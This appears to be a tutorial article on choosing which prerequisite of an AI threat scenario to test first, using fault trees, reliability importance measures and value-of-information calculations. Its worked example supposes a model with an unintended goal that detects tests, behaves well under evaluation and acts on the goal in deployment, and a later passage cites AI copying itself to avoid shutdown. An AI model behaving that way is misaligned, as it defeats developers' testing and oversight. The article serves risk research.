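# Choosing which prerequisite of an AI threat scenario to test first: importance measures and the value of information

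## The choice to be made, and a small scenario to work with

In AI safety research, a threat scenario describes a way in which an AI system could come to cause serious harm. Most scenarios require several conditions to hold together. The model must have some capability, it must be disposed to use that capability badly, and someone must have put it where it can do damage. Each condition is a prerequisite of the scenario, and it either holds or does not. Researchers can test prerequisites one by one, but they rarely have time to test them all, so they have to choose which to test first. Two bodies of theory bear on this choice. Reliability engineers use importance measures, which measure how much the failure of a whole system depends on each of its parts. Decision theorists use the value of information, which is the loss a decision-maker can expect to avoid by seeing a result before deciding.

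Much testing covers only capabilities, so it is easy to forget that a threat scenario needs several conditions to hold at once. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) treats a model's capabilities as sources of risk rather than risks in themselves, because harm also depends on who uses the model and how well the targets defend themselves. A team that finds a dangerous capability has therefore established only one of the scenario's prerequisites.

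Suppose a company is about to release a new model, and its safety researchers have one threat scenario in mind, with four prerequisites to check and enough people to run one experiment at a time. To learn whether the model can tell a test from real use, the team could ask it to sort a few hundred transcripts, some from evaluations and some from customers, which might take a week. Learning whether training has left the model with a goal nobody intended could take months, and the answer might still be unclear. To learn whether the company's staff check the model's advice, the team could plant some bad advice and count how much of it the staff miss. The team will probably not have all four answers by the release date.

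The team could choose its first test by several rules of thumb, which give different answers. It could start with the prerequisite it doubts most, since a negative result there might rule out the scenario. It could also start with one that the scenario cannot happen without, or with the experiment that takes only a week. To compare these rules, the team first has to write down how the prerequisites combine.

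### The scenario as a fault tree

A fault tree is a diagram of how prerequisites combine to produce a scenario. The outcome to be avoided, called the top event, is at the top; here it is the scenario, T. Lines run down from it through logic gates to the basic events, which here are the prerequisites. For the event above a gate to occur, an AND gate requires everything beneath it to be true, while an OR gate requires only one thing to be true. The analyst works backward from the harm, asking at each level what would have to be true for the event above to happen, and stops at conditions simple enough to investigate.

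The example has four prerequisites:

| | Prerequisite | Probability that it holds |
|---|---|---|
| A | Training has given the model a lasting goal that its developers did not intend | 0.2 |
| B | The model can tell tests from real use | 0.9 |
| C | The model gets direct control of systems that matter | 0.5 |
| D | Staff act on the model's advice without checking it | 0.4 |

They combine as T = A and B and (C or D). The probabilities are invented round numbers that keep the arithmetic short, and they don't describe any actual model.

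A model with an unintended goal does little harm if the goal shows up in testing, because the developers would then retrain the model or withhold it. So the scenario also needs B, which lets the model behave well whenever it is tested and act on the goal later. The model also needs some way to affect the world, either directly, such as through control of a payment system or a server cluster, or indirectly, through people who follow its recommendations. Either route is enough, so an OR gate joins them.

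This tree is heavily simplified. It treats the harm as certain once the right prerequisites are in place, whereas a real model in that position might never get a suitable opportunity, or might try and fail. A fuller tree would include a suitable opportunity and a successful attempt as further events under the AND gate, but four events are enough to show how the calculations behave.

Engineers summarise a fault tree by its minimal cut sets. A cut set is any collection of basic events that together bring about the top event, and it is minimal if every member is needed. *Quantum Fault Trees and Minimal Cut Sets Identification* (2024) defines this formally by writing 1 for each basic event that occurs and 0 for each that does not. The configuration is a minimal cut set if the tree's output is 1 and changing any of the 1s to 0 makes the output 0. Multiplying out the brackets in the example gives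 "A and B and C, or A and B and D", so the minimal cut sets are {A, B, C} and {A, B, D}. All four prerequisites together also produce the scenario, but that set is not minimal because either C or D could be removed. Only three of the sixteen possible combinations of true and false therefore produce the scenario.

### What the probabilities mean

The 0.2 for prerequisite A expresses how strongly the team believes that this particular model has an unintended goal. Training has finished, so the model either has such a goal or does not, and a member of the team would think four to one against a fair bet. The probabilities for C and D are also degrees of belief, although they concern how people will deploy the model and not what is inside it. By contrast, a probability of 0.01 that a pump in a power station fails to start is a frequency, which may rest on records of thousands of starts. *The Role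 of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) recommends treating probabilities in AI risk as degrees of belief and revising them as evidence arrives, because historical data are scarce and the numbers have to come largely from expert judgment.

This reading determines what an experiment does. Testing for A changes the 0.2 and leaves the model as it was. A perfect test, one that always shows correctly whether the prerequisite holds, would change the 0.2 to 1 or 0, and the probability of T would change with it.

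To get that probability, assume that the four prerequisites are independent, meaning that learning whether one of them holds tells the team nothing about the others. The probability that several independent events all occur is then the product of their separate probabilities. The OR gate is easiest to handle through its failure. Neither route is open only if C and D are both false, which has probability 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, so at least one route is open with probability 0.7. Hence

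P(T) = 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.126,

or about one chance in eight. The cut sets lead to the same figure. {A, B, C} is complete with probability 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.09, and {A, B, D} with probability 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.072. Adding the two counts the case where all four prerequisites hold twice over, and that case has probability 0.036. Take it away once and 0.126 remains.

The example assumes independence for convenience, and the assumption is questionable. A company relaxed enough to give the model direct control may also employ people who do not check its advice, so C and D would tend to occur together. Jackson and colleagues observe that most current models of AI risk assume independence and that the assumption is rarely justified. They note that modellers make it because the number of pairs that might be related grows much faster than the number of parameters, from ten pairs among five parameters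 to forty-five among ten. The example has six pairs. Its numbers are open to dispute on other grounds too, but we need a definite set before we can see what difference a dispute would make.

### Where the tools come from

These methods are older than the field they are now being applied to. Engineers at Bell Telephone Laboratories introduced fault trees in 1962. According to Jackson and colleagues, the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975, was the first large-scale use of fault trees to estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure. In *System Reliability Theory*, Rausand traces the best-known importance measure to Birnbaum in 1969 and lists the Fussell-Vesely measure among the other standard ones. Birnbaum, a mathematician at the University of Washington, wanted to know which component of a system should get further development money to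 improve the whole system most per dollar, given the reliability of each component. He chose the component with the highest ratio of importance to cost. The safety team's problem is close to this one, except that an experiment provides information about a component without improving it.

The value of information has a separate origin. *The Value of Information in War*, a short popular account, credits the theory to Ronald Howard of Stanford in 1966 and explains it with the example of an umbrella. On a day with a 10% chance of heavy rain, a person who goes out without an umbrella risks ruining a $500 suit, an expected loss of $50. A weather forecast is worth something to that person only if it might change whether they buy an umbrella.

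Barrett and Baum (2016) applied a fault tree to AI risk in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe for Risk and Decision*. The tree's top event is a catastrophe caused by an AI far more intelligent than humans. It occurs only if six conditions all hold, including that containment fails and that human attempts to make the AI's goals safe fail. Barrett and Baum gave no probabilities because they considered many of the parameters too uncertain. At two points they drew gates labelled "AND/OR?" because nobody knew whether any one of several safety measures would be enough or whether all were necessary. They called this a key uncertainty worth researching, but did not calculate how much the research would be worth.

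Most work that puts numbers on such structures dates from 2025 and 2026. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) borrows methods from the nuclear and aerospace industries, but asks assessors for broad bands of likelihood instead of exact probabilities. It also warns that a classical fault tree may be insufficient for AI, because it maps the failures of separate components, while a neural network does not divide neatly into components and may fail in ways no analyst listed. The problem with components applies less to the scenario above, whose prerequisites are facts about the whole model and its surroundings, but the scenario could still omit paths to the threat. Touzet and colleagues then applied each classical technique to AI examples, including a fault tree for a disinformation campaign that destabilises an election. *A Methodology for Quantitative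 AI Risk Modeling* (2025) includes fault trees among the techniques for mapping the pathways to which an analyst then assigns probabilities.

None of this is settled practice. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) judge that the application of reliability engineering and hazard analysis to the most advanced AI systems "remains comparatively limited". Jackson and colleagues found no consensus on which formalism, such as fault trees or Bayesian networks, suits which class of AI risk.

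Searches of the preprint literature found no published use of importance measures or the value of information to order AI safety experiments. The searches did not cover blogs and forums, where much AI safety work appears, so an example may exist there. Several papers come close. Touzet and colleagues suggest using minimal cut sets to decide which pathways to quantify first, which ranks combinations of prerequisites but does not settle which member of a combination to test. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) is perhaps the closest. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough, and the paper uses priority scores to decide which doubt about the argument to investigate first, with weights that the safety team has to choose. *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* (2026) does use the value of information, and does not recommend a trial whose information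 would be worth less than the trial costs unless there is an independent reason to run it. But its trials are business pilots, used to decide whether to expand a commercial use of AI. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) ranks whole areas of safety research by how much risk progress would remove, how few people work on them and how tractable they are.

### Three questions about one prerequisite

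The question "Which prerequisite matters most?" combines three questions, which can have different answers even in a tree with four events.

The scenario cannot occur without B, because both cut sets contain it, but it can still occur without C, through D. Importance measures quantify differences like this.

Testing B looks like a less promising way to reduce the team's uncertainty about T than B's place in the tree suggests. The team already gives B a probability of 0.9, so a test will most likely confirm what the team believes and raise the probability of the scenario only from 0.126 to 0.14. A negative result would lower that probability to zero, but the team expects one only one time in ten.

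A test is useful for a decision only if its result could change that decision. Suppose a perfect test could settle whether staff act on the model's advice without checking it. P(T) rises to 0.18 if they do and falls to 0.09 if they don't. A developer who would withhold the model at any probability above 0.05 will withhold it either way, so the test has no value for that decision, however much the developer learns from it. A developer with a threshold of 0.1 would withhold the model today but release it if the test showed that staff check the advice.

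## Calculating Birnbaum and Fussell-Vesely importance

Engineers have devised many importance measures, and the choice of measure can change the ranking a good deal. A ranks far above B on Birnbaum importance, but the two tie on Fussell-Vesely importance.

### Birnbaum importance

The Birnbaum importance of a prerequisite is the probability of the scenario if the prerequisite holds, minus the probability if it does not. An analyst can calculate both by working out P(T) in the fault tree with the prerequisite set to true, then with it set to false.

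If A is true, the scenario needs only B and an open route, so its probability is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. If A is false, the scenario cannot happen. A's Birnbaum importance is the difference between these two probabilities, 0.63. The same calculation gives B an importance of 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14.

C takes slightly more work because the scenario can happen without it. If C is true, the OR gate is satisfied whatever the staff do, and P(T) is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. If C is false, the scenario requires D, and P(T) is 0.18 × 0.4 = 0.072. C's importance is the difference, 0.108. For D the two values are 0.18 and 0.09, so its importance is 0.09.

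Haugen and Rausand, in *Importance of Basic Events*, derive this difference from the rule of total probability. Write p for the probability of the prerequisite, and P1 and P0 for the probability of the scenario with the prerequisite true and false. Then

P(T) = p × P1 + (1 − p) × P0 = P0 + p × (P1 − P0).

The graph of P(T) against p is a straight line whose slope is the Birnbaum importance, which is why textbooks often define the measure as a partial derivative. The slope shows how much an error in the estimate of p would change P(T). If the true figure for A were 0.3 instead of 0.2, P(T) would rise by 0.063, to 0.189. An error of the same size in D would change P(T) by only 0.009.

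If the prerequisites are independent, P1 and P0 depend only on the probabilities of the other prerequisites. A's importance is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, which doesn't depend on A's own probability of 0.2. Two researchers who agree about everything except A, which one puts at 0.02 and the other at 0.8, will both calculate 0.63 for A's importance. They will disagree about B's importance, which is 0.014 for the first and 0.56 for the second. Haugen and Rausand remark that one may regard it as a weakness that the measure leaves out a part's own probability. This can also be convenient for an engineer, because it separates a part's position in the system from the part's quality.

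Among prerequisites joined by an AND gate, the least likely therefore has the highest importance. A scores 4.5 times as high as B, which is the ratio of 0.9 to 0.2. Under an OR gate the order reverses, and the likelier prerequisite has the higher importance. C makes a difference only when D is false (probability 0.6), and D makes a difference only when C is false (probability 0.5), so C scores higher. Rausand reaches the same results for systems of working components, where the gates are swapped because a system that needs all its parts fails if any one of them fails.

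He also shows that Birnbaum importance equals the probability that the prerequisite is critical, meaning that the states of the others leave this one to determine the outcome. C is critical when A and B hold and D does not, which has probability 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.108, as before.

These readings agree only if the prerequisites are independent. Suppose that C and D tend to go together, so that both hold with probability 0.35 instead of 0.2, while each keeps its own probability. Learning that C is false then lowers D's probability from 0.4 to 0.1. P(T) with C false falls to 0.018, and the difference between P(T) with C true and P(T) with C false grows to 0.162, but the probability that C is critical is still 0.108. If a company blocks the model's access to important systems, its staff remain as careless as they were, so 0.108 is the right figure for the effect of blocking. A researcher who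 discovers that the company would never have granted such access also learns something about how careful the company is, so the right figure for the effect of that discovery is 0.162. Rausand warns that the derivative definition does not work for dependent components, though he adds that analysts sometimes use the true-then-false calculation for them.

A team that can't agree on any probabilities can use structural importance, which sets every probability to 0.5. Birnbaum also devised this measure, and Contini and Matuzas (2010) describe it in *Components' Importance Measures for Initiating and Enabling Events in Fault Tree Analysis*. With this measure, A and B score 0.375 each, because each is critical in three of the eight possible combinations of the other three prerequisites. C and D score 0.125 each, because each is critical in one. The ranking depends only on the shape of the tree,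 so it doesn't distinguish A from B.

The same report covers large trees that an analyst divides into self-contained parts. If each prerequisite appears in only one part, its importance for the whole tree is its importance within that part multiplied by the part's importance. The OR gate in the example is such a part. Its importance is 0.18, because the scenario has probability 0.18 with a route open and zero without one. C has importance 0.6 within the gate, so its importance for the whole tree is 0.6 × 0.18 = 0.108, as before. If the team later splits A into finer conditions, such as a flaw in the training data and a failure to correct it, it can reuse A's importance of 0.63 and calculate only the importance of each new condition within A.

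All this assumes that making a prerequisite true never makes the scenario less likely. That holds in the example but won't in every AI scenario. A model that cannot tell tests from real use might wreck a live system because it mistakes the system for a test environment. A tree that included this route would contain B in one place and "not B" in another. Birnbaum importance can then be negative, as Contini and Matuzas point out. Prerequisites can still be ranked by its absolute value, but that hides whether each one makes the scenario more or less likely.

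### Fussell-Vesely importance

The Fussell-Vesely importance of a prerequisite is the probability that at least one minimal cut set containing it is complete, given that the scenario has happened.

A and B each have a Fussell-Vesely importance of 1 because they belong to both cut sets, and the scenario happens only if at least one of those sets is complete. C belongs only to {A, B, C}, which has probability 0.09. Dividing by the scenario's probability, 0.126, gives C an importance of 0.714. D belongs only to {A, B, D}, which has probability 0.072, so its importance is 0.072 / 0.126 = 0.571.

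If the team held exactly these beliefs about each of 1,000 models, it would expect the scenario to happen with 126 of them. In 54 of those cases, the model has direct control and staff check its advice. In another 36, staff act on unchecked advice and the model has no direct control. In the remaining 36, both routes are open. C's cut set is complete in 54 + 36 = 90 of the 126 cases, and D's in 36 + 36 = 72. The scores of C and D add up to more than 1 because the cases with both routes open count towards both.

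Analysts often approximate the exact calculation by adding the probabilities of the cut sets. In Haugen and Rausand's version, they add the probabilities of the cut sets containing the event and divide the sum by the probability of the top event. For A this gives (0.09 + 0.072) / 0.126 = 1.29, which cannot be a probability. The approximation works for pumps and valves that fail once in thousands of demands, because two cut sets are almost never complete together. Prerequisites of AI scenarios may have probabilities near one half, and for those analysts have to subtract the overlap between cut sets.

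Every prerequisite that all routes need has a Fussell-Vesely importance of 1, however likely it is. If the scenario required A, B and C together and had no alternative routes, it would have a single minimal cut set, and all three would score 1. Fussell-Vesely importance therefore cannot rank the members of a pure conjunction. This is a serious limitation for AI threat scenarios, many of which are mostly conjunctions. In Barrett and Baum's tree, all six conditions for the catastrophe would tie.

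The measure is more useful where a tree branches into alternative routes. It shows which route is more likely to be open if the harm occurs, and so which to examine first. Here that is direct control, at 0.714, rather than unchecked advice, at 0.571. The measure can also help a company choose which route to close, although a different quantity, which confusingly often has the same name, is better for that.

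### A second definition under the same name

Many analysts use "Fussell-Vesely importance" for the fraction by which P(T) would fall if the prerequisite could not occur. If the company rules out direct control, P(T) drops from 0.126 to 0.072, which is a fractional fall of 0.054 / 0.126 = 0.429. If the company instead makes sure that staff check all advice, P(T) drops to 0.09, a fractional fall of 0.286. A and B still score 1, since P(T) drops to 0 if either cannot occur.

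This fractional fall is the same thing as criticality importance, a measure that textbooks define as the Birnbaum importance multiplied by p and divided by P(T). The equation for the straight line shows why. Subtract P0 from both sides and

P(T) − P0 = p × (P1 − P0).

The left side is the fall in P(T) when the prerequisite becomes impossible, and the right side is p times the Birnbaum importance. Dividing both sides by P(T) shows that the fractional fall in P(T) equals the criticality importance. For C, this is 0.5 × 0.108 / 0.126 = 0.429.

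The two definitions give different values because of the 36 cases in which both routes are open. Closing the direct route doesn't prevent the threat in those cases, because the model can still succeed through the staff. The cut-set definition counts them toward C's importance, and the fractional definition excludes them. A manager who took 0.714 as the share of the risk that removing C would eliminate would expect P(T) to fall to 0.036, but it would fall only to 0.072.

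Bäckström, Krcal and Wang (2024), in *Importance Assessment in PSA with Advanced Calculation Approaches*, trace how the names came to be swapped. When an analyst adds up cut sets without subtracting the overlap, the two definitions give identical answers. In the example that sum is 0.162, and C scores 0.556 under both definitions. For decades, engineers dealing with rare failures could treat the two as one measure with almost no loss of accuracy. Exact calculation methods have since made the difference visible. Bäckström and his co-authors work for RiskSpectrum, a company whose software offers such a method, so they have some interest in the matter, but their argument holds regardless. The overlapping cases do not change when the event's probability changes, so a measure of what the event contributes should leave them out. They recommend the fractional version for setting priorities and keep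 the cut-set version for quick approximation.

The advice seems right for prevention. It is safest to reserve "Fussell-Vesely" for the cut-set definition, call the other measure criticality importance, and check which one a given software package reports.

The two measures can differ greatly when the probabilities are high. If C and D each have a probability of 0.99, both routes are nearly always open, and each prerequisite has a cut-set score of 0.99. Yet closing one route would reduce P(T) by only about 1%, so each has a criticality importance of 0.01. Someone reading only the criticality importance might conclude that neither route deserves attention, although closing both would prevent the scenario altogether. Borgonovo (2007), in *Differential, criticality and Birnbaum importance measures*, found that neither criticality importance nor Birnbaum importance extends to groups of events.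 An analyst should therefore calculate the effect of closing several redundant routes together rather than infer it from the individual scores.

### Risk achievement worth and risk reduction worth

Two other measures are common in the nuclear literature. Risk achievement worth is the scenario's probability if the prerequisite holds, divided by the scenario's present probability. Risk reduction worth is the scenario's present probability divided by its probability if the prerequisite does not hold. *Reliability Importance Measures* (Borgonovo, 2022) credits risk achievement worth to *Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications* (Vesely, Davis and colleagues, 1983), written under contract to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). *Two Measures of Risk Importance and Their Application* (Vesely and Davis, 1985) proposed using such measures to set priorities for inspections, reliability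 programmes and refitting existing plants.

If A turned out to be true, P(T) would go from 0.126 to 0.63, so A has a risk achievement worth of 5. The full set of values is:

| | Probability | Birnbaum | Fussell-Vesely (cut sets) | Criticality | Risk achievement worth | Risk reduction worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.63 | 1 | 1 | 5 | undefined |
| B | 0.9 | 0.14 | 1 | 1 | 1.11 | undefined |
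| C | 0.5 | 0.108 | 0.714 | 0.429 | 1.43 | 1.75 |
| D | 0.4 | 0.09 | 0.571 | 0.286 | 1.43 | 1.4 |

Risk achievement worth is the same for C and D, because either one is enough to satisfy the OR gate. Risk reduction worth is undefined for A and B, because the scenario has probability zero if either is absent, and the ratio would divide by that zero.

The table can also help identify which definition of Fussell-Vesely importance a source uses. Laitonen and Niemelä's *Analyzing system changes with importance measure pairs* relates risk reduction worth to Fussell-Vesely importance by RRW = 1 / (1 − FV). For C, the fractional value gives 1 / (1 − 0.429) = 1.75, which matches C's RRW, whereas the cut-set value gives 3.5. An analyst can therefore infer that "FV" in this formula means the fractional definition.

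### How nuclear regulators use the measures

A nuclear plant has thousands of pieces of equipment, and the NRC has long imposed special requirements on those it classes as safety-related. The NRC's *Risk-Informed Categorization and Treatment of Structures, Systems and Components* (2004) set up a voluntary alternative in which plant operators sort equipment by how much it contributes to safety and may drop some of the special requirements for equipment that contributes little. In 2006 the NRC issued a guide for trial use that accepted a sorting procedure from the Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry body. The procedure sorts equipment into four classes, according to whether it is safety-related under the old rules and whether it is significant under the new analysis. The requirements are relaxed mainly for equipment that is safety-related but not significant.

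Importance scores are only one input to the choice of class. Under the institute's guideline, NEI 00-04, a panel of experts reviews the results together with information about the plant's design and its layers of protection. As a precaution, the guideline's procedure generally classes more equipment as significant when an operator has no quantitative analysis of some hazard. The NRC's guide is stricter and allows no relaxation for equipment that a non-quantitative evaluation relies on.

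For numerical cut-offs, the clearest statement comes from the body of experts that advises the NRC on reactor safety. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, in *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2000), reported that in some applications equipment counts as highly significant if it meets any one of these conditions:

- Fussell-Vesely importance above 0.005 together with risk achievement worth above 2
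- Fussell-Vesely importance above 0.1
- risk achievement worth above 100

Other applications used different numbers, and some operators gave one measure more weight than the other. Laitonen and Niemelä say that industry guidance for a separate rule on maintenance combines both risk worths with the cut sets that make up the top 90% of core damage frequency, the expected rate of accidents that damage the reactor core.

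The committee called the definition of importance "somewhat arbitrary" and noted that nobody knew how the choice of cut-offs related to core damage frequency. It would have preferred operators to calculate each option's effect on that frequency, but it accepted importance measures where that calculation is too hard. It also warned that gaps in the underlying risk model distort the scores. In the small example, suppose the team has overlooked a third route, open with probability 0.5, in which the model persuades outsiders to act for it. Adding that route halves C's Birnbaum importance, from 0.108 to 0.054, and raises A's from 0.63 to 0.765.

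Laitonen and Niemelä, who work for Finland's nuclear regulator, found another problem with the usual pair of measures. They modelled a water line with one pump and one valve, then added a second pump and valve in parallel. The probability that the system fails dropped from about 0.01 to 0.00002. The line's pipe did not change, but its Fussell-Vesely importance rose from 0.001 to 0.47 and its risk achievement worth from 99 to 47,400. Under the committee's example cut-offs, the pipe would have moved into the highly significant class because the rest of the system had become safer. Its Birnbaum importance stayed at 1. Laitonen and Niemelä prefer to plot each component's Birnbaum importance against its probability of failure. These two quantities do not depend on each other, and their product is the component's contribution to the risk.

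The nuclear cut-offs do not carry over to AI scenarios. All four prerequisites in the example have a Fussell-Vesely importance far above 0.1, so the cut-off would rate them all as highly significant. Contini and Matuzas note that risk achievement worth can never exceed 1 divided by the probability of the top event, so its maximum in the example is about 7.9 and a value of 100 is impossible. Such cut-offs make sense for a plant with thousands of components and a very small overall risk. The Finnish result carries over better, because Fussell-Vesely importance describes shares of whatever risk there is. Even a scenario with one chance in a million gives a score of 1 to each prerequisite that all its routes need, so the measure cannot help a team choose between prerequisites of different scenarios.

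### Repairing a part and testing a belief

*Reliability Importance Metrics* (2021), course notes from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU), lists the usual reasons for calculating importance. An engineer may want to improve a component, schedule its maintenance, stock spares for it, install a duplicate, or work out which component most likely caused a failure. In most of these tasks the engineer is deciding what to repair or protect, and even the last one concerns a failure that has already happened.

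Finding good input data takes up much of the time in a fault tree study, so Haugen and Rausand suggest calculating Birnbaum importance from rough estimates first, then spending most of the effort on data for the events that score highest. They say collecting more data on events with very low scores may be a waste of time. A safety team that followed this advice would begin with A.

The advice works well if the estimates are all about equally rough, because an error of 0.1 then matters most where the slope is steepest. But a team may be far surer of one prerequisite than of another, and neither Birnbaum nor Fussell-Vesely importance reflects how sure the team already is. Suppose months of earlier work have convinced the team that A is almost certainly false, so that its probability is 0.001 instead of 0.2. A's Birnbaum importance is still 0.63 and its Fussell-Vesely importance is still 1,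 yet even a perfect test would have 999 chances in 1,000 of confirming what the team already believed. If the team had no idea about A and put it at 0.5, the test would be as likely to find the unintended goal as not, but neither score would change.

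## How much uncertainty a test would remove

A perfect test of A would change the probability of the scenario from 0.126 to 0.63 if A holds, or to 0 if it doesn't. The difference between 0.63 and 0 is A's Birnbaum importance. How much the team can expect to learn depends on that difference and on how likely each result is.

### From importance to variance

Variance takes both into account. Let T be 1 if the scenario happens and 0 if it does not. For someone who gives the scenario a probability of P, the variance of T is P × (1 − P). This is 0 if they are certain either way, and highest, at 0.25, if they think the scenario is as likely as not.

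The team's present variance is 0.126 × 0.874 = 0.1101. If the test rules out an unintended goal, the variance drops to 0. If the test finds one, the variance rises to 0.63 × 0.37 = 0.2331, so the team would be less certain about the scenario than before. The team expects that result one time in five, so the expected remaining variance is 0.2 × 0.2331 = 0.0466. On average, the test removes 0.1101 − 0.0466 = 0.0635.

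There is a shorter route to this number. By a theorem known as the law of total variance, the variance that a test removes on average equals the variance of the probabilities it might lead to. Write p for the probability of the prerequisite and I for its Birnbaum importance. Today's P(T) is the weighted average of the two possible results, so it lies (1 − p) × I below the higher one and p × I above the lower one. Squaring each distance and weighting it by its probability gives

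uncertainty removed = p × (1 − p)² × I² + (1 − p) × p² × I² = I² × p(1 − p).

For A this is 0.63² × 0.16 = 0.0635, as before. The factor p(1 − p) is the variance of the team's belief about the prerequisite, so the formula multiplies the team's uncertainty about the prerequisite by the square of the difference the prerequisite makes to the scenario.

| | Birnbaum importance | p(1 − p) | Variance removed | Share of variance | Share of entropy |
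|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.0635 | 57.7% | 65.2% |
| B | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.0018 | 1.6% | 3.8% |
| C | 0.108 | 0.25 | 0.0029 | 2.6% | 3.6% |
| D | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.0019 | 1.8% | 2.3% |

(The last column uses another measure of uncertainty, which comes up below.)

B drops from second place to last when the prerequisites are ranked by how much variance a test would remove. B still affects the scenario more than C does, but the team is already nearly sure about B, at 0.9, while it gives C a probability of 0.5. A's lead grows because the formula squares the importance. A's Birnbaum importance is 4.5 times B's, and testing A would remove 36 times as much variance as testing B.

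If every route needs a prerequisite, testing it can still remove much of the variance when the team is almost sure that it does not hold. The share removed simplifies to I × (1 − p) / (1 − P(T)), which approaches I as p approaches 0. The share falls to zero as p approaches 1, which is why testing B removes so little. If the team has almost ruled out an unintended goal and puts A at 0.001, a perfect test of A removes only 0.0004, or 160 times less than before. Yet this is still 63% of the variance the team has, and testing B, C or D would remove less than 0.02% of it. A remains the best test within the scenario, but the scenario now offers little to learn, and the team might do better to work on a different one. The team can use shares to rank the prerequisites of one scenario, but it needs the absolute amounts to compare scenarios.

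The four shares add up to 63.7%. No single test can remove any of the remaining 36.3% of the uncertainty, because it comes from how the prerequisites combine. For example, learning that the model can tell tests from real use matters a good deal, but only if the model has an unintended goal.

The formula holds even when the prerequisites are not independent, as long as I is the difference between the two conditional probabilities rather than the chance that the prerequisite is critical. In the earlier case where C and D tend to go together, that difference is 0.162 for C and P(T) is 0.099, so a test of C removes 7.4% of the variance instead of 2.6%.

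### Entropy and scoring rules

Variance is one of several measures of uncertainty, and scoring rules help explain the choice among them. A scoring rule is a formula for grading a probability once the outcome is known. The Brier score is the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 or 0, so lower scores are better. Someone who forecasts 0.126 and believes it expects a score of 0.126 × 0.874² + 0.874 × 0.126² = 0.1101, which equals the variance. The variance a test removes is therefore the improvement in Brier score that the team can expect from seeing the result.

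The logarithmic score charges the forecaster minus the logarithm of the probability they gave to whatever happened. The penalty that a forecaster expects under this rule is the entropy,

H(P) = −P log P − (1 − P) log(1 − P).

Entropy calculated with base-2 logarithms is in bits, and an even chance has an entropy of one bit. The team's belief about T has an entropy of 0.546 bits. The expected fall in entropy from a test is H(P(T)) − p × H(P1) − (1 − p) × H(P0), where P1 and P0 are again the probabilities of the scenario with the prerequisite true and false. For A, the expected fall is 0.356 bits, or 65.2% of the original 0.546 bits.

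A ranks first by a wide margin on both measures. B ranks last by variance but second by entropy, just ahead of C, because a negative result for B would rule out the scenario, while a negative result for C would leave its probability at 0.072. The logarithmic score gives certainty a lot of weight, since a forecaster who is certain and right receives no penalty and one who is certain and wrong receives an infinite penalty. Under the Brier score, a move from 0.072 to 0 makes only a small difference.

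*CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) reviews several such measures, including the expected absolute change in belief, and notes that they can rank the same questions differently. In the example, the expected absolute change gives the same order as variance: A, C, D, B. So the team can trust that A ranks first, but should not put much weight on the order of the other three.

Entropy also has a second form, which forecasting researchers often prefer. The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far a new probability P′ has moved from an old one P:

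P′ log(P′/P) + (1 − P′) log((1 − P′)/(1 − P)).

Averaged over the possible answers, this divergence equals the expected fall in entropy, but for a single answer the two can differ, even in sign. If a test finds that the model does have an unintended goal, the divergence is 1.00 bits, but the entropy of the team's belief about T rises by 0.40 bits, so the team has learned a great deal and become less certain. If the test finds no such goal, the divergence is 0.19 bits and entropy falls by 0.55 bits. Weighted by the probabilities of the two answers, 0.2 and 0.8, the average divergence and the average fall in entropy are both 0.356 bits.

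### Two studies of what would change forecasters' minds

The best evidence on how such measures behave for real beliefs about AI comes from two studies by the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that researches how people make predictions and how to improve them. In both, people estimated how much the answers to nearer-term questions would change their forecast of a catastrophe by 2100. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), a project that ran from May 2022 to October 2023, developed a way of interviewing experts to find informative questions. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) brought together people who disagreed sharply about the danger to work together in April and May 2023. Rosenberg (2025) later discussed the limits of this kind of collaboration in *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, published in the journal *Risk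 Analysis*.

Both studies use the same metric. Call the catastrophe U and the nearer-term event c. Each participant gives three probabilities: P(U), P(c), and P(U|c), the probability of the catastrophe if the event happens. The researchers work out the fourth, P(U|not c), from the requirement that the two conditional probabilities average to P(U). The score is then

P(c) × KL(P(U|c), P(U)) + P(not c) × KL(P(U|not c), P(U)),

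where KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the first probability from the second. The institute calls this score "value of information", but it takes no account of any decision, so "expected belief update" is a clearer label here.

People who are already nearly certain cannot expect to learn much from any test, so the researchers also divide the score by its maximum, the entropy of P(U). This maximum is what a participant would expect to gain from learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. The resulting percentage is the share of entropy in the table above.

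In an example from Rosenberg and colleagues, Alice gives the catastrophe a 20% chance and AI copying itself and avoiding shutdown by 2030 a 35% chance. If that happens, her forecast of the catastrophe rises to 28%. Her forecasts must average to 20%, so her forecast if it doesn't happen must be (0.20 − 0.35 × 0.28) / 0.65 = 15.7%. In base-10 logarithms the two divergences are 0.0080 and 0.0027, and their average, weighted by 0.35 and 0.65, is 0.0045. The entropy of a 20% forecast in the same units is 0.217, so the question's value is 2.08% of the maximum, which matches the published figure. The variance formula gives (0.28 − 0.157)² × 0.35 × 0.65 / 0.16, or about 2.2%, so the choice between the two measures hardly matters for Alice.

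### Interviews as a source of questions

McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 21 experts on AI or existential risk and three superforecasters, who are generalists with an outstanding record on short-term predictions. The researchers defined the catastrophe as the human population falling below 5,000 before 2100, with AI as a proximate cause. In interviews of about an hour, they asked each person to name events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would greatly change their estimate of the catastrophe's probability. A team of writers turned the answers into 75 questions precise enough to settle.

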